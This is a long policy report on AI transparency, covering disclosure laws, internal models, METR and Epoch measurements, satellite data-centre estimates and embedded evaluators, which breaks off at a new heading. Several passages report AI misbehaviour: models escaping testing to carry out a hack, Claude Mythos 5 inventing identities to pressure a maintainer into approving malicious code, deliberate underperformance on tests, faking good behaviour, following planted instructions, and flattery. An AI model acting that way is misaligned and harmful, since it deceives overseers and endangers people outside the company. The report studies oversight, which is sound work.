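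Their favourite success was restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles County, where restaurants have displayed a letter grade at the entrance since 1998. Diners see the grade as they choose where to eat, and can go elsewhere if it is poor. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 failed because people did not know what to do when the level changed from yellow to orange.

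Even the evidence from restaurant grades is weaker than it once looked. In 2003, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell after the grades were introduced. In 2019, Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the evidence and attributed the fall to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the earlier figures in southern California. If a large letter on a restaurant door may not have made diners healthier, there is little reason to expect much from a hundred-page PDF that few customers open.

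System cards fit this cycle badly. Their formats differ, so readers can't easily compare them, and few people choose a chatbot by its safety tests. Business customers, however, can question a supplier before signing a contract. The three highest scorers in the transparency index all sell mainly to businesses, though they may also have fewer valuable secrets to protect. Five of the biggest developers, all members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

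If a company never sells a model, it has no customers who can respond to what it discloses about that model. Employees, investors, voters and legislators might react, but more slowly, and they need facts that companies have little commercial reason to publish. This is the best argument for requiring disclosure by law.

### State and European law

The most important disclosure laws are California's SB 53 (September 2025), New York's RAISE Act (December 2025, amended March 2026) and the European Union's AI Act. Companies can sign the AI Act's Code of Practice to show that they comply with its rules for general-purpose models. Illinois has since passed a similar law.

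| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Model rules since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heavier duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | The same thresholds, for models available in New York | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations or by designation |
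| Public | Safety framework; a report on each model released | Safety framework; a report on each model released | Summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
| Officials only | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Technical documentation; full safety documents; serious-incident reports |
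| Redaction | For trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal duties | Allowed, including for sensitive commercial information | Allowed for sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

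*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning behind the law. Regulating AI early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. Companies choose and disclose their own safety practices, and the state checks their disclosures.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework. This gives published promises legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise little, or to word their promises so vaguely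 that nobody could prove a breach.

Developers must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model. Smaller companies have to give only basic facts, such as a contact address, release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not require benchmark scores, training data or energy use. A system card with the required items is enough, and most cards contain much more, so the law mainly stops large developers from publishing less than they already do. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including voluntary ones, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This gives readers a little more reason to believe what developers disclose voluntarily.

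SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report for a model that stays inside the company, because it counts a model as deployed only when the company makes it available to somebody else. The developer's framework must describe how it manages risks from internal use. Summaries of the risk assessments go to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Both these summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The legislature's reason was that releasing such reports might threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

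That is a fair reason to withhold the details of an unfixed security flaw, but not the number of incidents. From January 2027, the office must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymous and aggregated form. So few companies are above the thresholds that naming them would sometimes reveal more than the state wants to, but a total without names won't help anyone decide which company to trust.

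The Hugging Face hack was the first serious test of SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI's models had escaped from testing and carried it out. Yet Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, found that the law did not apply, apparently because of how it defines a critical safety incident. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and other harm generally counts only if it reaches the law's catastrophic thresholds. A model that deceives its developer can also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the omission a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. Fung, Graham and Weil's cycle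 operated in this case, but the facts that set it off became public without the incident-reporting rules.

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, and only against large developers. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company big enough to receive one, so embarrassment is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine. A company that redacts a published document must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. It is too early to judge how strictly the state will apply these rules. In November 2026, Singer and colleagues still considered it up to California to choose which companies the law should cover and how detailed frameworks should be.

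New York has copied most of California's system. In March 2026 it amended its RAISE Act, adopting California's revenue threshold and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, cutting the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the act. The attorney general enforces the act, and citizens cannot sue under it. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, according to CSIS, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

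New York also differs in having created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, so the office could ask for better information without waiting for a new law (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Under the act's section *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office and renew it every two years. The state cannot enforce the act before it takes effect in January 2027.

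The EU's rules cover more companies and more kinds of harm than the American laws, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, but they also send more of the information to officials. Every provider of a general-purpose model has to publish a summary of its training content. Training content is among the subjects on which companies scored worst in the transparency index, so the public may learn something from these summaries that it wouldn't learn under the American laws. Companies that sign the safety part of the Code send the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each of their riskiest models, but publish only summaries, and only where these are needed. Charnock and colleagues note that the reports must say how the company has used a model to develop and oversee other models, which is information that outsiders lack.

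The possible fines under the Act are also much larger. A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could owe up to $600 million. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, so there has been little time to complete a case. The Act's duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the European market, so they may not apply to a model the company doesn't release. The Act doesn't cover military systems, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the US federal government.

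### Bills in Congress

None of the three main federal proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. The FRONTIER Act would do the most for the public. Its August version, as Mowshowitz described it in *AI #179 Part 2*, would extend the approach of SB 53 and RAISE to the whole country, with published safety frameworks, model reports, reports on the risks of internal use, incident reports and rules for redaction. If it followed the state laws closely, the reports on internal use would still go only to officials. Its sponsor has since revised the bill, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

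Transformer's account of the other two bills mostly covers government powers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of their models' unintended behavior. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

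A regulator with these powers would know far more about hidden models than anyone outside the companies does now. What citizens learned would depend on what the regulator had to publish. Under an approval system, they could at least learn that a model exists and that officials have judged it safe, if the decisions and the reasons for them were public. If the regulator had no duty to publish, MONITOR and SAFE AI might improve oversight considerably but not public monitoring.

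### Disclosure about internal models

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code says exactly which facts about internal models companies should make public, and Charnock and colleagues have tried to fill this gap. They propose 15 questions about what the models can do, what work they do, what safeguards apply and who is in charge of them. Knowing that companies would resist answering all 15, they give priority to four:

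- Which worrying kinds of behaviour does the company watch for in its internal models, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How, broadly, do the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to the company's training process does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is the cleverest. If a company reported that experts had reviewed nine in ten changes last year and only two in ten this year, a reader with no technical training could see that AI was taking over the work of building AI. The second question is too easy to dodge, because the word "broadly" lets a company give an answer such as "somewhat stronger in coding". The longer list does include scores on public benchmarks, which should be among the priorities, though Charnock and colleagues warn that the strongest models may be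 close to the maximum on some of the tests.

They take the arguments for secrecy seriously. Revealing a sudden shift of computing power towards internal research may frighten a company's rivals into racing. Details of safeguards could help attackers, or a misbehaving model, get round them. A company that expects to have to publish bad news may also stop looking for it. For most of these problems they recommend publishing short summaries, some after a delay, and giving the details to regulators or independent evaluators. That seems right for safeguards, but companies could still avoid looking for bad news, which is a reason to require certain tests as well as the publication of their results.

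Charnock and colleagues also want companies to report separately on internal models every 90 days, or sooner if their use changes significantly. A system card describes a model at the time of its release, but companies can continually retrain and redeploy an internal model. Large developers already have most of the material for these reports because they have to prepare quarterly summaries for California. However, outsiders can't easily check what a company writes about a model they have never seen. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to lie because the reports leave a written record, but companies are more likely to leave things out than to lie.

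AI companies have recently begun to voluntarily publish their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a graph of its models' perplexity over time in November 2026 and that Anthropic soon did the same. Such a graph can show whether progress at one company is speeding up. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautioned that the figures are not comparable between companies and miss much of what models gain from later training. A company could also make its figure look worse without weakening the model.

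### Patel's 90-day rule

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. His proposal amends one from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had just called for a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days between training a model and using it to develop a stronger one. Under Amodei's rule, a company could wait out that period without releasing the model to the public. Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

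Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen if nobody intervenes. Preparing a model for release takes work that does nothing to improve the next one, such as building safeguards for customers and dealing with lawyers. Releases that threaten jobs may also provoke a reaction from governments that quiet internal use would not. Income from customers also matters less to a company that hopes to reach superintelligence first. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes a passage in which Patel cites a leaked letter from an investment fund. According to the letter, Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all use of its Claude models, up from less than a tenth in the first half of the year. These figures are an investor's estimates, but they are consistent with the trend Patel fears.

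Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public*, which made a similar proposal a week before Patel, uses a METR chart of Anthropic's models to give a rough estimate of the gap between internal and public models. Between late February and late September 2026, the internal models led by an average of about five points on a capability index. That number won't mean much to most people, but someone outside the company was able to calculate it and could do so again next year.

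Mills reported that some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI think their best models are too dangerous to release, which seems a decisive objection to Patel's rule. Patel argues in reply that if a company can't trust its monitoring to stop a customer from making a biological weapon, it shouldn't trust the same monitoring to catch a model sabotaging its successor. On this view, a model that is safe enough to build the next one is also safe enough to release to the public, for the same reasons.

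Patel's argument is persuasive about monitoring but less so about misuse. A perfectly obedient model could be fairly safe among a few hundred vetted researchers and very dangerous among millions of strangers, some of whom would ask it how to make a nerve agent. Keeping that model internal would not show that the company distrusts it. The argument is much stronger for a model that might deceive or disobey its developers, because vetting staff does not reduce that risk. A workable rule would have to treat these two dangers separately, which would give companies an incentive to describe every danger as misuse.

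AdamYedidia, who likes the proposal overall, doubts that 90 days without trouble would be good evidence that a model is fit to build its successor. Another problem is that Patel would allow the public version to refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it for that purpose. The public would then be unable to test the model on the work that the waiting period is about. Users might still find other faults, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery.

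Mowshowitz fears that the incentives would be "too perverse". A company in a hurry might release a model with weak safeguards to start the waiting period, or charge so much that hardly anyone used it. It might also sell a weakened version and call it the same model. Enforcing the rule would require checking which model a company uses internally, which regulators mostly can't do under present rules. Patel wants the rule to apply to the whole industry, but an American law could not make a Chinese company wait.

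For informing the public, though, the rule has an advantage over every document described above, because people could test the model themselves. A milder rule could bring some of the same benefit with less danger. It would require a company to publish a system card within days of first using a new model to develop its successor, even if the company never planned to sell the new model. The card would include scores on the same benchmarks as the company's best public model. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes SB 27, a California bill of 7 December 2026 that would make companies wait before using new models for AI research. Requiring a public system card during that wait would add little work, since companies would have to test the model anyway.

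## Measuring AI progress from outside the companies

Outsiders can measure some things about AI without waiting for a company to disclose them. They can buy access to a released model and test it, study satellite pictures of a data centre, or collect news reports of accidents. Companies have much less control over these measurements than over the system cards they write. But each method captures only part of what citizens want to know, and none works on an unreleased model.

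### Time horizons

The best-known outside measurement of AI ability is METR's time horizon. Most benchmarks give a percentage score, from which readers can learn little about what a model could do at work, and strong models soon score close to 100%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring ability in human working time instead.

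The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. One of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, is to pick which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of about thirty. Software scores every attempt.

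METR hired skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person took an hour and another took four, the length is two hours, while the ordinary average would be two and a half.

An AI agent then attempts the same tasks several times each, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. Without logarithms, the formula is

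*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is ½, so the horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

Suppose the best fit for some agent is a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 1. Its chance of completing a half-hour task is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, and its chance of completing an eight-hour task is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If a model released a year later has a horizon of 16 hours, the horizon has doubled three times, or once every four months. METR estimates the doubling time across many models by fitting a line to the logarithms of their horizons. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

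A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours. The agent usually finishes much faster, and its chance of success varies among tasks of that length rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

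Horizons also vary enormously between kinds of work. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require the AI to read a computer screen, according to a note by one of the original paper's main authors that METR (2026) published in January. A benefits office would also need a success rate far above 50%. METR can't yet measure a 99% horizon, which would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, according to the note.

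### When models outgrow the tasks

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs the agent to fail a good number of long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, but only 31 take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest.

The confidence intervals widened as models improved. For o3, a 2025 model with a horizon of about two hours, the interval ran from 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours and the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered that guess much too conservative.

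METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours (about one to seven eight-hour working days), according to the technology news site The Decoder. METR described the figure as "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks", and now warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to test an early version, so even the best-known outside measurement depended partly on a company's permission.

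METR added Mythos to its time-horizon chart in May. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical study from October, still had Mythos as the last point. Many people used the chart to follow AI progress, but it gained no new models for about five months while companies kept releasing stronger ones.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. People have to judge some of this work, which takes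 longer than scoring it with software, but a chart without such tasks would make AI look more evenly capable than it is.

The growth trend is more trustworthy than the figure for any single model, because errors in measuring how long tasks take people tend to lengthen or shorten all the horizons together. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent timing error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR (2026) found that most reasonable changes to its statistical model lower its recent 50% horizon estimates. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses different tasks, gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, three times METR's estimate, but its doubling time of 4.8 months is close to METR's for recent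 models.

The trend depends on the choice of tasks, though. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with METR's old task set and 131 with the new one. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold and look equally large on the chart.

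### One scale from many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, publishes a broader measure called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. Suppose models A and B score 40% and 90% on an easy test, and models B and C score 20% and 60% on a hard one. A and C have no test in common, but B took both, and comparing each with B puts C well above A. Epoch estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty by finding the values that best reproduce all the known scores. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it.

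Nguyen and Fithian point out that Epoch's index can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie ability to anything outside them, such as human working time, but that this makes the index harder to interpret. When Epoch launched the index in 2025, it set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Those models came out about 14 months apart, so at that pace five points is three or four months of progress.

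Some forecasters convert index scores into time horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these conversions with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on AI's performance in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies probably choose tasks and judge success differently from METR, so exaggeration is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But METR has found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when software checks it. Horizons from benchmarks are therefore probably optimistic as a guide to planning around AI at work.

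### Leaked questions and tuned models

Outsiders can estimate how much leaked test questions have raised a model's score. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote more than a thousand arithmetic problems to match a popular benchmark that had been online since 2021. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems. The strongest models' scores barely dropped, so leakage could not have been the main reason for their high scores.

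A company can also tune a model to a benchmark. In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered a special version optimised for conversation. The version that the public could download ranked around thirtieth when the site added it.

Benchmarks can overstate real-world ability even when nobody is aiming at a particular test. Companies train models on large numbers of tasks that software can grade, because correct answers can then be rewarded automatically. Benchmarks use the same kind of task because it can be scored automatically. According to METR's January note, a tester who wants gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world ability has to make them more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard. Tests can also understate ability. METR's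 *Progress Report* (2026) warns that capable models may hold back, and describes work on detecting deliberate underperformance.

Testers can protect their tests by keeping questions private, writing new ones and checking the records of each run for cheating. METR keeps some tasks private and has several people check any run that looks suspicious, which is partly why an evaluation takes at least a week or two. However, readers can't inspect private questions, so although they depend less on the company's claims, they have to trust the tester a little more.

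### Data centres from above

Large data centres need land, electricity and cooling, all of which are hard to hide. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch AI estimated the capacity of a major Chinese site in Inner Mongolia.

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment indicates how much power its computers can draw. Epoch bought high-resolution satellite images, identified the type, size and number of cooling units, and calculated a capacity of 286 megawatts for four buildings on one campus. It left out almost identical buildings in another part of the campus, which had far fewer cooling towers than AI chips would need.

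The images also suggested which buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists the clues by date, including vapour above the cooling towers, parked cars, and coloured ghosts around the fans, which appear when the blades move between colour exposures. For one building without these signs, Epoch found a local government announcement that its completion filing had gone through in September 2026, and allowed three more months for installing servers. The other three were already running and, after an allowance for empty racks, were using about 170 megawatts.

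Satellites cannot photograph the chips inside the Horinger data centre, so Epoch inferred them from its own estimates of Huawei's sales. It assumed that chips go into use four months after sale, and estimated that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together these equal 81,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines this unit as a chip's peak number of operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100, which makes each 910C worth about 0.76. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger.

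The 90% interval for Horinger is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has about 3% to 12% of its capacity, which puts it far behind even at the top of the interval. However, this comparison covers only two sites, not China's total capacity. Epoch found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Permits can also be useful evidence, especially when compared with images. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American advocacy group, counted 35 gas turbines in aerial photographs of the Colossus 1 site in Memphis. The company had applied for a permit for 15, and the mayor had said that only 15 were running. Thermal images then showed heat coming from 33, which gave local residents information about their air that neither the company nor the city had provided.

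Many such records together can show a trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used public data to list more than 500 systems, and Epoch AI has found that the record capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Capacity limits what a company can train, but the company can use the same chips to serve customers or to develop a model that nobody outside hears about. The owner of a site may also not be its user. Epoch lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, for example, which belongs to SpaceX's AI business.

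### Incidents and rates of harm

Tests and satellite images reveal little about whether AI is hurting anyone. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative each try to record such harm in a public collection.

| | OECD AI Incidents Monitor | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| How reports arrive | Software collects news articles | Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article |
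| Who sorts them | AI, for the most part | Human editors |
| What it includes | Actual harm ("incidents") and plausible future harm ("hazards") | Alleged harm or near-harm |
| Main advantage | Speed and breadth | More careful grouping of reports about one event |
| Main weakness | Entries of very uneven relevance | Gaps where volunteers and editors don't look |

The OECD's *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks* is an example of the entries' uneven relevance. The Pentagon had withdrawn 25 years of unclassified reports because it feared that adversaries could use AI to combine them into profiles of weapons' weaknesses. An AI-generated explanation classifies this as a hazard and correctly notes that no harm had occurred. But a count of the month's entries would include this decision about documents along with injuries and frauds.

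Even a perfectly sorted list would not give a rate of harm, which is the number of harms divided by the number of occasions on which harm could have happened, as in road deaths per billion miles. If reporters always catch the same share of AI harms, and their reports double while use triples, harm per use has fallen by a third. But reports can also double with no change in harm, just because reporters become more interested in AI. Surveys count the people or firms that use AI, not how often they use it or for what, so they don't supply the number of occasions.

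The counts also ignore the scale of harm. Between 2013 and 2015, software at Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. A database can record that as one incident, just as it would a chatbot that misinformed a single airline passenger about a refund. Many people who are harmed never appear in the databases, such as job applicants who don't know that software rejected them. Incident databases are better for looking up precedents than for measuring harm. An official buying fraud-detection software can learn what to ask the supplier from one well-documented case like Michigan's.

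### Who pays for outside measurement

Outside measurement is expensive, and the companies being tested provide some of the help. METR acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. METR relies mainly on donations and has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Still, it makes about a thousand runs to evaluate one model, and a company that disliked the results could stop supplying the tokens. Testers and developers also hire from the same small pool of people. A researcher who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper was working at Anthropic by the time it appeared.

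Epoch AI had a more serious conflict of interest over FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult math problems. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch made the funding public only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, and said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems. The score may well have been fair, but OpenAI's funding and access gave readers reason to doubt it, and they should have been told about both from the start.

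Incident trackers depend on other sponsors. The OECD is funded by member governments, some of which use AI in ways they would not want recorded as harmful. The AI Incident Database began at the Partnership on AI, whose partners include large AI companies, and now relies on donations, grants and volunteers. Satellite estimates have an advantage here because Epoch can buy pictures of Huawei's buildings without Huawei's cooperation.

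Publishing the data reduces the need to trust whoever funded the research. METR publishes its results task by task, so Nguyen and Fithian could redo its calculations with different methods. ErnestScribbler could too, but had to ask METR for more data to check whether stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks, a pattern that could bias the estimated doubling time.

### What outside measurement reveals about military AI

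Outsiders can't run benchmarks on a classified system, but armed forces also buy commercial models. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Public scores for those companies' models give a rough idea of how well they could handle an army's programming or paperwork. They don't show how often a system with military data and different safeguards would mistake a civilian lorry for a military one.

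A satellite might find a large data centre on a base, but it can't detect the computer that runs a drone's software, which can be small enough to hold in one hand. Wreckage is sometimes more informative. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published a list of parts from a Russian attack drone, the V2U, which included an Nvidia module suited to recognising images on board. Photographs of a recovered part are good evidence that the drone can carry such software, even when they come from a government at war with the drone's operator, but they are not evidence of how often the software makes mistakes.

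Incident trackers are the least useful way to track military AI because they depend on press reports. Reporters often can't reach the site of a strike, and if they do, the damage doesn't show whether software proposed the target. The testing reports that the Pentagon withdrew were among the few official sources on how weapons performed before they reached a battlefield, and outsiders can't repeat those tests.

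## Independent evaluators inside AI companies

Outsiders can study a company's unreleased models, training records and internal decisions only if the company gives them access. An independent evaluator is a body outside the developer that examines models or practices and reaches its own conclusions. In embedded evaluation, its staff work inside the company with access close to that of employees. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best case to study. It gave the public an estimate of how fast unreleased models were improving, but omitted most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

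### The parts of independence

Whether an evaluator is independent depends on who chooses it, who pays it, what it can see, what it can publish, and whether the company can dismiss it. Few evaluators do well on all five. One with its own funding may be free to publish its findings but have no access to the company's internal work, while one the company pays may have full access but report only to the company.

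The ratings below are rough judgements of how free three kinds of evaluator are from the company they examine.

| | METR at Anthropic | Commercial auditor | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | Weak: Anthropic invited it | Weak: the company hires it | Strong: the government created it |
| Who pays | Fairly strong: donors, plus free tokens from the company | Weak: the company | Strong: taxpayers |
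| What it may see | Strong: internal data and staff, though the company can refuse requests | Varies with the contract | Partial: models before release, by agreement |
| What it may publish | Partial: its conclusions, minus any non-public facts the company removes | Weak: usually the client decides | Partial: it chooses what to publish but keeps companies' secrets |
| Whether the company can dismiss it | Weak: yes | Weak: yes | Fairly strong: no, but the company can stop giving access |

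METR is the most financially independent of these evaluators. Its *Updates* report about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need any one company's fees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) confirms that Anthropic paid METR no money for the November assessment but gave it free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

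Commercial auditors usually get their fee from the client and often hope to sell it other services. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year, and Congress then barred auditors from selling many such services to the listed companies they audit. Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators. Accenture also has a business group that sells services built on Anthropic's models, and it planned to train about 30,000 staff to use the models. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so it hardly depends on Anthropic, but this business gives it a reason to stay on good terms that a charity funded by donations lacks.

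The British government set up its institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million. The institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements and can publish findings that embarrass a company or the institute itself. In one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic disclosed the incident and that the institute's own investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. The incident also shows that evaluators can endanger people outside the company.

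The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, evaluates AI models for the US government. It publishes guidance on testing and full evaluations of some models, particularly Chinese ones that anyone can download. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their tasks. CAISI needed no company's permission for that test. It has published much less about unreleased American models. In late 2024, under its former name, it issued joint reports with the British institute on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But when it found two security holes in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, the fullest public account came from OpenAI, which had fixed them within a business day. Citizens can therefore learn a fair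 amount about foreign models from CAISI, but they depend mostly on what developers choose to disclose about American ones.

### Anthropic's terms for evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. By the time Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October, a METR team had begun to receive this access. The company was also working with Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and in early talks with others.

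Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as figures on compute and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. They should have expertise, including in how a model can fake good behaviour in a test. They also shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

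Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and almost the same access as its own risk team, according to a Japanese news story by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR team's risk analyses, according to the same story.

The earlier terms had been much worse on paper. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they had worked only from the company's internal risk report. A company has little to remove from a review when the evaluators have seen little, so better access can lead to a more heavily redacted report. Publication rights therefore matter more as access improves. Reuters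 has reported on negotiations over these rights.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

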